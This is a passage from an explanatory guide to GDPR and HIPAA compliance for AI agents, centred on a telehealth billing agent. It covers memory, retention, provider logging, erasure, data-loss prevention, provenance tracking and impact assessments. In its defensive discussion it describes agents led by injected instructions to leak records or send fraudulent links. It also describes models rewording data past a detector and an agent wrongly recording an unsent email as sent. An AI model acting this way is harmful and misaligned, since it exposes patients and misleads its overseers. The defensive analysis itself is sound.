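**Separate memories.** A company can divide an agent's memory by purpose, case or user with physically separate stores, strict logical separation, or only labels that a search filters on. Labels cost the least but fail if a search omits the filter. In the AEPD's example, a customer-service agent keeps every case in one store, and a customer extracts other people's details by injecting instructions into the chat. Separate stores also make retention easier to manage, because the company can set a different limit for each purpose.

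An organisation can disable long-term memory for a whole activity or only for risky subtasks. The AEPD distinguishes this from prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored, which leaves the data in place. Switching memory off also prevents a malicious instruction in one patient's message from persisting into later cases. The company could turn off the billing agent's memory while a patient's record is open and afterwards let it save only a language preference.

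**Expiry dates.** Each category of data gets its own retention period, and unused or outdated entries expire automatically. The AEPD also wants organisations to search memory for login credentials that the agent no longer needs. If the language note expires too early, the agent may greet the patient in English once, so the company can set a short limit for that note.

The AEPD advises logging only the origin and type of each request to a shared model, so that the model's log doesn't collect every activity's prompts. Each activity then keeps whatever content it needs in its own log, under its own retention limit.

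### Zero data retention and its exceptions

The no-logging advice is hard to apply when an outside provider runs the model, because the provider writes the log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Its main interface for building agents also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider does not keep the content of a request or its answer after serving the request. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to customers they approve, with exceptions that are important for agents.

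**Stateful features.** These are features that have to store something to work, and they include much of what providers sell for building agents.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model request | No content stored, apart from an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours | No content stored; cached material stays in memory for a set time |
| Hosted agent sessions | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
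| Uploaded files | Until deletion or an expiry date | Until deletion or an expiry date |
| Code execution | Until the temporary workspace expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic does not block features that fall outside a zero data retention agreement, so a developer who turns on code execution creates a stored copy and gets no warning. Organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for health data get an error message for most features those settings don't cover. Anthropic says these organisations don't also need zero data retention, because HIPAA requires a provider to protect PHI but does not require immediate deletion.

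The billing agent's design works well with zero data retention because the company's own application resends the conversation, so the provider doesn't need to store it. If the provider stored the session instead, the application could send the patient's record just once, but the stored copy would remain until someone deleted it. Under zero data retention, sending the record repeatedly seems less risky than having the provider store it.

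**Abuse checks.** OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention. After giving written notice, it may also declare a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. Anthropic may keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years.

Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since 9 June 2026 the company has kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. By default, no employee can read the data, but a small group of reviewers can open flagged content.

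Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected that the rule made these models difficult to use with sensitive information. Anthropic responded with a system that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The default is still 30 days, despite the article's headline, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, among the models the default applies to. Eligible customers can temporarily get zero data retention for these models for internal business applications. The telehealth company would have to ask whether an agent that answers patients counts as internal.

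**Legal orders.** Both providers reserve the right to keep data when the law requires it. That clause looked like a formality until 2025.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted logs of ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had deleted, but OpenAI's later replies did not say whether it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs that a user had asked it to delete or that a privacy law might require it to delete. In June a district judge rejected OpenAI's request to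 reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as developers using OpenAI's API without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored content to preserve.

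The two sides then negotiated an end to the duty, which stopped on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever those accounts were.

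The dispute over logs continued in January 2026, when the court upheld orders to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations false (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

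If the telehealth company had been using OpenAI's interface without zero data retention in the summer of 2025, the order would have covered the Seville patient's data. The later exemption might not have helped her, because it depended on where a request originated and the company's application sends its requests from the United States. An order like this can therefore override the 30-day limit in a provider's terms, and the company should say so in its privacy notice.

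The company could also face such an order itself, for example if a patient sued over a refund. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as sufficient reason to delete possible evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. Without such a system, the telehealth company would have to stop deleting everyone's data to preserve one patient's.

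### Erasing one patient from memory and indexes

If the Seville patient asks the company to erase what its agent has stored about her, telling the agent to forget her would leave every copy in place. To delete the copies, the company has to take these steps.

1. **Find the entries.** Every note and indexed passage needs a patient code in its metadata, the descriptive fields stored beside the text. A search by meaning could miss a note that mentions "the double charge" without her name.
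2. **Delete the text and its embedding together.** Software can sometimes reconstruct much of a passage from the embedding alone. Many index programs first mark an entry as deleted and remove it from disk only during a later clean-up, so the company has to run the clean-up and check the result.
3. **Correct anything the model wrote from her data.** If the agent has summarised five complaints, including hers, the company should delete the summary and generate a new one from the other four. It needs a record of each text's sources for this, which the application already keeps if it computes residency tags.
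4. **Pass the request on.** The company instructs its processors to delete their copies and tells other recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
5. **Deal with backups.** The company keeps a short list of erased codes and repeats the deletions if it ever restores an old backup.

The GDPR normally gives the company one month to tell her what it has done. If OpenAI hosts the search index, OpenAI removes the data from its servers 30 days after the company deletes it. The company should therefore start at once and tell her when the last copy will be deleted. Removing one person's data from a trained model would be much harder, but the company doesn't need to, because neither provider trains on business customers' data without their permission.

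### A schedule for the billing agent

Only the 12-month period in the schedule below comes from a rule, and that rule covers only systems within the scope of PCI DSS. The company applies it to all event records so that it has one period to manage. The company chose the other limits on its own copies and would have to justify them to a regulator. The schedule leaves out the patient's medical record and the refund in the company's accounts, because the company would keep both even if a clerk had handled the complaint.

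| Copy | Limit | Reason | Who deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 30 days after the complaint closes | The patient may reply or dispute the refund | The company's application |
| Long-term memory | Language preference: 12 months after last use. Appointments: never stored | Only the language helps with later bills | The memory database, by expiry date |
| Search index | Same day as the source complaint | The index has no purpose without the source | The company's indexing software |
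| Trace: content | 30 days | Developers need it to find faults | The company's logging system |
| Trace: event records and key table | 12 months | Audit and security | The company's logging system |
| Model provider's logs | None under zero data retention; otherwise usually 30 days | Provider's abuse checks | The provider |
| Payment service's records | The service's own legal period | Fraud checks and financial law | The payment service |
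| Email host's copy | 12 months | Proof that the company confirmed the refund | The host, on the company's instructions |
| Search company's log | The search company's own period | The query should contain nothing about the patient | The search company |
| Backups | 30 days | Recovery after a failure | The company, or the host that makes them |

If the patient asked for erasure 40 days after her complaint closed, the session, the indexed passages and the content of the trace would already be gone, and the last backups containing them would expire within three weeks. The company would delete the language note and the host's copy of the email. It would tell her that it is keeping the event records until the end of the 12 months because it needs them to show who opened her file.

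## Checking data before it leaves: how data-loss prevention works for agents

Retention limits deal with copies that somebody already holds, while data-loss prevention (DLP) software can prevent some of those copies from being made. It detects sensitive data leaving a system and applies a rule to it. Companies have long used DLP on email and shared files. To use it on an agent's requests and tool calls, the telehealth company has to decide where to check, how to recognise sensitive data and what to do after a match.

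### Where a check can sit

| Position | What the check can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | The patient's message and the tool results, before the provider receives them | Whatever the model writes next |
| Between model and tool | The arguments of each call and the conversation behind them | Tools that the provider runs itself, such as the web search |
| Gateway for all tools | Calls from every agent that connects through it | Calls that go around it; usually the earlier conversation |
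| Network edge | The address of every connection from the company's network | Encrypted content, unless the company decrypts it; agents that run in a provider's cloud |

Only a check on the model's input can keep the Seville patient's card number from the model provider. An agent needs that check on every request, because each tool result brings in new data, but mainstream products don't always provide it. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the Amazon cloud unit's filter for language models skips tool results and the arguments the model writes for tools. It would catch the card number in the patient's message but would not check her file when the lookup returned it. Microsoft's check on prompts to its Copilot assistant covers only typed text, so it would miss a card number in an uploaded bank statement. It can usefully block only the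 web search and let Copilot answer from internal documents.

A check that the application runs just before a tool call can use everything the application holds, including the patient's login and the complaint number, but each developer has to build it. Google Cloud offers a ready-made check, Model Armor, for MCP traffic to its own services. It scans tool calls and their results, but not "resources", the files and other material that an agent reads through MCP without calling a tool, which it lets through.

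A gateway applies the same rules to every agent behind it, no matter who wrote the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes one that checks each tool call against predefined rules on tools and inputs. Security staff can update the rules without changing the agent's code. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the gateway can also run content filters on the inputs of every call, including the arguments that the filter on the model skips.

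Only checks at the network edge can reveal an agent nobody approved. *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) and Sensitivity Labels*, a guide for financial firms, lists 14 places where a Microsoft customer can switch on DLP, including the browser and the network. The guide describes partial coverage as the most common failure, since data leaves through whichever place the firm forgot to cover.

### Recognising a card number

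The simplest detector is a pattern, which describes the shape of the data, such as 16 digits with or without spaces. Order numbers can have the same shape, so detectors for card numbers add a checksum, a calculation that the digits of a valid number must satisfy. Card numbers use the Luhn checksum. On the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, it works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
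2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none here.
3. Add up all the digits, including the eight 1s that stayed the same: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10. Since 30 is, the number passes.

The checksum is good at finding typing errors because changing any single digit makes a valid number fail. It is weaker at telling card numbers from other numbers. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits brings the total to a multiple of 10, so one in ten random 16-digit strings also passes.

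Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector that also uses nearby words as evidence. It reports high confidence if a number passes the Luhn check and a keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters, and low confidence if the number only passes the check. The keywords include Spanish phrases such as "número de tarjeta", which would help with the message from Seville. They also include "transaction number" and "reference number", which appear beside almost every long number in a billing system, so a charge number that passed the Luhn check could count as a high-confidence match.

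Stricter rules can also miss real card numbers. When Microsoft required keywords to be closer to the number, it warned in *Removing support for relaxed proximity matching in out-of-box sensitive information types* (2026) that customers might see fewer detections. Microsoft's detector also ignores reserved test numbers, so staff who test it with 4111 1111 1111 1111 will probably get no alert even if it is working. AWS's filter, by contrast, treats the last four digits alone as a card number, so it might mask "the card ending in 4821" in the patient's confirmation email even though PCI DSS allows that wording.

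### Recognising patients and health data

Names and skin complaints have no checksum, but for people it already knows, a company can use exact matching, which compares outgoing text with a table of real records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes tables of up to 100 million rows that a customer can refresh daily. The customer adds a random value, called a salt, to each entry, hashes the result and uploads only the hashes. The software hashes the text it scans in the same way and looks for matches.

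Exact matching raises few false alarms, but it has to find something distinctive, such as a patient number, before it checks for a name or birth date nearby. If a customer starts from something as common as full names, the software can time out and miss real matches, according to Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching*. Exact matching also can't match a patient who registered after the patient list was last refreshed. The telehealth company couldn't use exact matching for card numbers because it keeps only tokens, not a list of card numbers to compare against.

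Trained classifiers can recognise text that has no fixed form, such as a referral letter. Microsoft's classifiers learn to recognise a type of document from hundreds of examples. AWS's filter for personal data also relies on a trained model, and AWS advises customers to give it plenty of surrounding text and to avoid single words or short phrases. That is a serious limit for agents, because many tool arguments are that short, and "Rosario" on its own could be a patient, a city or a street.

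The company can avoid guessing by labelling records at the source and having software carry the labels along. A Copilot conversation shows the most restrictive label among its sources, and Word and PowerPoint files created by Copilot Studio agents inherit the highest-priority label, according to Microsoft. But new content from Agent 365, Microsoft's system for running customers' own agents, does not inherit labels, so a summary of a confidential file does not carry the file's label, like a memory note that has lost its residency tag.

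### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the data it looks for is rare. Suppose a large company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and 1,000 of them contain card data. A detector that finds 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 990 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones each day.

| | Contains card data | No card data | Total |
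|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Detector raises no alert | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts are real, or 9%. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each, one day's alerts would take 366 hours. Detecting every card number would add only ten real alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, because it would leave 999 false alarms, and about half of all alerts would be real. If the false alarms came from random digits that matched only a pattern, adding the Luhn check would achieve that reduction, since nine in ten would fail it.

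The company can also check fewer calls. If all the card data were in the 100,000 calls that contain free text, and the detector checked only those, it would raise 990 false alarms and 990 correct ones. The company would have to be sure that no other calls contained card numbers.

Microsoft warns that false alarms tire security staff, who then miss real risks. Where a single match is trivial, it suggests alerting only above a minimum number of matches. That works when an employee emails a spreadsheet of customers, but an agent that handles one patient per call might never reach the minimum, however many patients it handles in a day.

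### What happens after a match

The company can choose among five responses.

- **Allow** the call and record the match, as in the log-only trial that Navaie recommends for his software gate.
- **Redact** the data. AWS's filter can replace a name with the placeholder "{NAME}". A summary usually survives this, but an email tool can't deliver to a placeholder.
- **Replace it with a token.** The model could address its email to "PATIENT_1", and the application would insert the real address just before sending. The tool then works normally, and the model provider never receives the address.
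- **Ask a person.** The AEPD suggests requiring an express action by the user, where a process needs it, before an agent sends data to third parties or in bulk.
- **Block** the call.

Asking a person is the most flexible response, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them, as with approvals of routine refunds. The company should save human review for rare, serious calls and let software handle the rest.

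When DLP blocks an action, Agent 365 doesn't notify the agent, so Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* tells the agent's owner to watch the alerts. Without a notification, an agent might record that it had told the patient about her refund when the email was never sent. The telehealth company runs its own application, so it can return an error to the model. The model may then reword the email in a way that gets past the same detector, so the application should pass the case to a person after the first or second block.

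Some tools only report matches and leave the response to the customer. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes one such service. As with the software gate, the company also has to choose whether to block or allow requests when a scanner fails. MuleSoft, whose gateway software can call AWS's filter, rejects requests by default if the filter fails or takes too long, but a customer can choose to let them through unchecked. The default is the better choice for calls that could carry health or card data.

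### Why agents are harder than email

An employee's email reaches the DLP software as one finished message with a known recipient, but an agent may send data by many other routes. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that agents' prompts and responses don't pass through the channels that older policies cover. A policy that names only users and groups leaves out agents without warning. An agent outside every policy produces no entries in the DLP reports, so an empty report can mean either that no data leaked or that no policy covered the agent.

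Coverage also depends on the type of agent. According to Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, its Purview compliance software offers full protection for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents, partial protection for those built in Copilot Studio or Foundry, and none for Anthropic's Claude Enterprise agents. Even for Agent 365, Purview's DLP covers only exchanges between agents and people in chat, email and shared files. It records tool calls in the audit log but doesn't block them. Microsoft Defender can block risky tool calls at the Agent 365 gateway, as Trent explains in *Runtime Protection for Agents*. Microsoft planned to let developers build Purview's checks directly into agents but paused the rollout in October, according to *Purview SDK embedded in Agent Framework SDK* (2026), a notice to customers.

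The data also changes on the way, because a model rarely copies a record word for word. It may paraphrase "acne, moderate" as "her skin trouble", translate the record, convert it into another file format, or spread it over several calls that each look harmless. This happens in ordinary work, but an attacker can also try to cause it through prompt injection, so content checks protect better against accidents than against attacks. A counter that runs across the whole task can catch some of what a check on single calls misses. The AEPD recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it accesses or sends data on a large scale.

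The hardest tool calls to judge are legitimate ones that send more data than the task needs. In Navaie's scheduling example for the IAPP, the assistant needs only the dates a doctor has proposed, but it uploads the doctor's whole message to an outside summarising service to get them. A detector might find health data in the message, but it would also find it in a proper referral, and nothing in the text shows that the task needed only the dates. Limiting the form of the arguments works better here. The AEPD advises rigid formats for tool parameters. If the billing agent's refund tool accepted a reason code instead of a free-text comment, the model would have no field in which to mention dermatology.

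### Content, origin and destination

The checks described so far are based on the content of a call. A company can instead track where the data came from, which researchers call provenance tracking, or allow calls only to listed destinations.

Suppose the agent searches old complaints for a similar case and finds one from the patient in Ohio. The model then writes to the patient in Seville, "We made the same mistake last week with someone on acne treatment." The email contains no name or number, and emails from this company often mention skin conditions, so a content check would probably pass it.

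With provenance tracking, the application attaches to each record a list of who may receive it. The calculation is the same as for residency tags, with recipients in place of regions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that a call may send data out only if every recipient may read it. *SPA* (2026) describes a system of this kind in which each step is at least as confidential as its most sensitive input, so rewriting a text can't make it less confidential. The Seville patient isn't on the list for the Ohio complaint, so the application blocks the email however the model worded it.

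*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines data tracking with content checks. Before the agent starts, the company registers each sensitive record with its owner, category, text and permitted recipients. Software then intercepts every call that writes or shares data, identifies the destination and works out which records could have influenced the call. If the recipient is neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden, a checker compares the outgoing text with those records. This comparison can catch a paraphrase or partial copy that a scanner of the outgoing text alone would miss.

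Tracking blocks too much for the same reason residency tags do. Once the agent has read the Ohio complaint, the application would also stop an email to Seville that said only "Your refund is on its way". One remedy is to split the work between two models, so that the model that plans the steps never reads the sensitive or untrusted text. In *SPA*, the model that reads this text can't call any tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes several systems built on this separation and traces the underlying idea to research from the 1970s.

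A list of permitted destinations is much simpler and needs no judgement about content, but it works well only if its entries are specific. An approved email service can deliver to any address, so the telehealth company should have the application fill in the address from the patient's account, as it does with the patient number.

| Event | Content check | Provenance tracking | List of destinations |
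|---|---|---|---|
| The Ohio patient's story goes into the Seville patient's email | Probably passes | Blocks | Passes |
| The agent sends a scanned bank statement to an unlisted converter | Blocks only if the software can read the scan | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Your refund is on its way", after the agent has read the Ohio complaint | Passes | Blocks, wrongly | Passes |
| The Seville patient's whole file goes into an email to her | May flag it, along with many proper emails | Passes | Passes |

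No method in the table handles every case correctly. A company with limited time should start with the list of destinations and fixed formats for arguments, because they take little work and are predictable. It should then add a content check for card numbers, which are easy to recognise. Provenance tracking takes the most work because the company has to label its records first. It makes most sense for an agent that handles several people's records in one task.

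### Copies inside the scanner

A scanner has to receive sensitive data to find it. An outside company that runs one needs the same agreements as any other recipient, and a scanner that receives card numbers is in scope for PCI DSS. Google Cloud may also send data to another jurisdiction for screening where Model Armor has no local service.

Masking data for the model can leave the original elsewhere. If a company has turned on logging of requests to the model, AWS logs the full, unmasked request even when the filter has masked the card number. The filter's trace also contains the matched value, so that the application can use it. The company could therefore keep the number away from the model and still store it in plain text in two places, which would break the PCI DSS rule on stored card numbers. AWS offers a separate setting that masks data in the logs.

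The more precise methods create larger collections of sensitive data. An exact-matching table covers every patient, even if it holds only hashes, and the registry in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* contains the text of each sensitive record. The telehealth company should run such a registry on its own systems and load only the records that the current task involves. Its alerts, like the event records in its logs, should give only the type of data, the tool and the complaint number, not the matched text.

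## Impact and threat assessments for high-risk tools

Checks on outgoing data take staff time and block some harmless work, so the telehealth company has to decide which tools justify the strictest checks. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to complete a written risk analysis, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A DPIA covers a whole activity, such as handling billing complaints. Threat modelling, which systematically lists what could go wrong in a system and what would prevent it, adds the detail about each tool.

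### When an agent needs a DPIA

Article 35(3) names three cases in which a controller always needs a DPIA:

- It evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means, and the resulting decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.
- It processes special category data or criminal records on a large scale.
- It systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

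In other cases the controller has to judge the risk. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, lists nine criteria that the EU's data protection regulators set out in 2017:

1. evaluation or scoring of people
2. automated decisions with legal or similar effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
5. large-scale processing
6. matching or combining datasets
7. data about vulnerable people, such as children or employees
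8. innovative technology
9. processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service

Processing that meets two criteria will usually need a DPIA, and meeting one is sometimes enough. The billing agent meets two because it handles health data and uses new technology. Patients may also count as vulnerable, because they depend on their clinic. The company therefore needs a DPIA even if it has too few Spanish patients for the processing to be large-scale. An agent that compared suppliers' published prices would meet only the criterion on new technology, so the company could reasonably decide that it needed no DPIA.

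The AEPD accepts that agents are a new technology but does not think every agent needs a DPIA. The need depends on the activity and the type of agent, so a company might need a DPIA when an agent handles billing complaints but not when the same agent orders stationery. If a DPIA for the activity already exists, the company must review it when an agent takes over part of the work. Even without a DPIA, the AEPD expects a new round of risk management, because an agent changes the nature of the processing and can raise or lower existing risks.

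National authorities also publish lists of processing that needs a DPIA. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, part of the Digital Omnibus, would keep the DPIA requirement but replace the national lists with EU-wide ones and add a common template and method. Negotiations continue, so the current Article 35 still applies.

### The European template, part by part

The law sets the minimum content of a DPIA but not its format. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft from March, offers a format. Organisations may use any method, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), but national authorities plan to adopt the template as their only one or align their own with it.

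| Part | What the owner of the billing agent would write |
|---|---|
| 0. Overview | The controller, its representative in the EU, the processors and sub-processors, the reason for the DPIA, and what it leaves out and why |
| 1. Description | The data, the purposes, a diagram of the data flows from collection to deletion, and the components that handle each stage |
| 2. Analysis | The legal basis and the condition for using health data; for each item of data, why the agent needs it, who receives it and how long they keep it; the measures that protect patients' rights |
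| 3. Necessity and proportionality | The harm the agent could do while working as planned, the alternatives the company considered, and why the benefits justify the intrusion |
| 4. Risks | What accidents, faults and attacks could do, how likely and severe each would be before and after extra measures, and who will carry out those measures by when |
| 5. People consulted | The data protection officer's advice, and patients' views or the reason for not seeking them |
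| 6. Decision | Rejected, approved, approved on conditions, or sent to the data protection authority |

Much of the material for the first three parts is already in the record of processing, the analysis of roles and the retention schedule. The last part matters most when a high risk remains after every measure, because the company must then abandon the plan or consult the authority before it starts. Rijo notes that the authority has eight weeks to advise, and six more in complex cases.

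The division between parts 3 and 4 fits agents poorly. Part 3 covers the processing as the company designed it, and part 4 covers abnormal events. If the model adds the Seville patient's name to a search phrase, the company did not plan the disclosure, but no component has failed and nobody has attacked the system. The disclosure should go in part 3, because the company chose a design that lets the model write any search phrase. In part 3 the company has to justify choosing that design over a list of approved phrases, whereas in part 4 it could simply estimate that the event was rare.

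The d.pia.lab, a research group on impact assessments at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, commented on the EDPB's draft DPIA template. It praised the template's structure and its focus on the people whose data an organisation processes, but asked for a clearer account of how proportionality and risk assessment relate. It also wanted a glossary, firmer criteria for severity, likelihood and acceptable risk, better coordination with the AI Act, and guidance on systems that serve several activities, as most agents do. The group recommended involving the people affected more systematically and creating public repositories of DPIA results. PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* (2026) reports that some privacy professionals found it "mind boggling" that the EDPB had taken almost eight years to produce a template.

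According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, comments on the March draft of the template closed on 9 June, and the EDPB has to review them before it adopts a final version. The EDPB announced final versions of other documents in its news from its September meeting and from November, but not of the template. The March draft is therefore still the one to use.

### Other assessments, and what one document can serve

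The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published its draft template on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January. Unlike the DPIA template, the final version will be compulsory, and organisations will have to notify a market surveillance authority of the results. The company would probably not need this assessment for its billing agent, but a public hospital would need one for an agent that ranks emergency patients.

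California's rules on risk assessments, in force since January 2026, are part of the state's consumer privacy law. That law largely exempts PHI, so the billing agent falls mostly outside it, but an agent that used website visitors' data for marketing might be covered. HIPAA's risk analysis does cover the billing agent, but it concerns the security of electronic PHI and does not require the company to consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

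The telehealth company can still do much of the work once. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, starts with one description of the data, the operations, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by separate parts for the DPIA and the fundamental rights assessment. The company could likewise write one description and one list of threats for both its DPIA and its HIPAA analysis. It would need separate conclusions, because the DPIA has to justify the processing itself, and the HIPAA analysis has to cover the American records that the DPIA can leave out.

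### Ranking the tools

The template has no method for choosing which tools to examine first. The company could score each tool from 1 to 3 on the data it could receive, whether anyone can undo its actions, and where it sends data.

| Score | Data the tool could receive | Undoing the action | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about a person | Easy, or the tool changes nothing | The company's own systems |
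| 2 | Contact or payment details | Possible with effort or someone else's help | An outside company whose contract covers the data |
| 3 | Health data or full card numbers | Impossible | An address the model chooses, or a company without such a contract |

The data score should reflect the worst case, which for a free-text argument is everything the model has read so far. The model provider receives data from every tool, so the company should assess the provider once for the whole agent instead of adding it to each tool's score.

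| Tool | Data | Undoing | Destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, with free text and any address | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Web search, with free phrases | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Long-term memory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Payment service, with fixed fields | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Patient-record lookup | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Web search ranks as high as email, although a search for refund times looks harmless. If the application chose the search phrase from an approved list, the data score would fall to 1 and the total to 7. If the application filled in both the address and the wording of an email, the total would fall only to 8, because the message would still show that the recipient is a patient and nobody could recall it once it arrived. The company should therefore examine email first. The AEPD also singles out email and file transfer as risks to confidentiality, and it advises controllers to make certain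 agent actions reversible by design. Holding each email for ten minutes would help if somebody could notice a mistake in that time.

The totals only rank the tools, and a tool with 8 points is not twice as dangerous as one with 4. A single high score may also deserve attention because, according to the EDPB's template, a very severe impact can make a risk unacceptable even if it is unlikely. Scores also depend on the agent's other tools. For example, web search would score 1 for data in an agent that read no personal data. The company therefore has to rescore every tool whenever it connects a new one.

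### Ten threats to one email

For the detailed work, the AEPD recommends LIINE4DU, a threat modelling framework that it introduced in 2024. The name abbreviates its ten categories. Applied to the email that confirms the Seville patient's refund, they could produce this list:

- **Linking:** The email host can connect this message with others to the same address and see how often she consults a doctor.
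- **Identification:** The email puts her name beside complaint number 5512, so anyone who also has the event records can tell whose complaint it was.
- **Inaccuracy:** The model writes the wrong amount or describes the wrong appointment.
- **Non-repudiation:** The email is lasting proof that she was a patient, which she may later want to deny, for instance to an employer.
- **Exclusion:** She no longer uses the address on file, and the company offers no other way to learn about the refund.
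- **Detection:** A relative sees the clinic's name in a notification on her phone and learns that she is a patient without opening the message.
- **Data breach:** An attacker hides an instruction in a message to the agent, and the agent emails another patient's record to the attacker.
- **Deception:** The same kind of instruction makes the agent send her a fraudulent payment link from the company's real address.
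- **Disclosure:** The email mentions her diagnosis, which she doesn't need to read to understand the refund.
- **Unawareness and unintervenability:** She doesn't know that software read her record, and she cannot correct the email before it goes out.

A security team would probably have found the breach and the fraudulent link without the framework. Most of the other threats can arise without an attacker, which is why the AEPD discusses threats from authorised processing separately from those such as prompt injection. Security and privacy views can differ widely on non-repudiation. Security staff usually want proof of who did what, but such proof can harm a patient who has reason to keep her treatment private.

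The categories overlap, so two teams may classify the same event differently. The relative's discovery, for example, is both a detection and a disclosure. This does no harm as long as both teams list it. The framework does not show which threats are likely, and a team that fills every category may make the important ones hard to find.

### The rule of two

The AEPD also describes a quicker test, the rule of two. It dates from 2021 and comes from browser security, and Meta and others have since adapted it to AI agents. Without human approval, an agent should do at most two of these things:

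1. process input that an outsider could have written
2. reach sensitive data
3. act automatically, inside or outside the organisation

In the AEPD's example, an email agent accepts messages from anyone, can open the user's sensitive files and sends replies without review. The AEPD concludes that no organisation should allow this configuration. The organisation has to remove one of the three abilities by having a person approve the agent's actions, cutting off its access to sensitive data, or letting it read only information whose integrity and safety the organisation can guarantee.

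The billing agent has all three abilities, as the payment-card council's similar warning about combinations suggested. The rule of two is broader than that warning, which concerned external communication. The rule also covers actions inside the organisation, including changes to the agent's long-term memory.

Having staff approve every refund would save little work, so the company would do better to split the agent in two, as the payment-card council recommends. The first model reads the patient's message and passes on only a reason code, and the second opens the record and starts the refund. Complaints that match no reason code go to staff.

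The AEPD treats the rule as a security minimum and a good starting point for analysis, but not as an answer to data protection questions. The divided agent would satisfy the rule even if its lookup returned the whole patient file, which would breach the GDPR's limit on unnecessary data. It would also satisfy the rule if an outdated appointment list led it to refuse a refund the patient was owed. The AEPD mentions accuracy and necessity in this context, along with the GDPR's limits on automated decisions about people.

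### A written assessment of the email tool

After this work, the assessment of the email tool can be short. The company might write the following for part 4 of its DPIA.

*Purpose:* to confirm a refund to the patient who asked for it.

*Data:* name, email address, amount, date of the charge and last four digits of the card.

*Recipients:* the patient, and the email host as processor.

| Risk | Before extra measures | Measure | After |
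|---|---|---|---|
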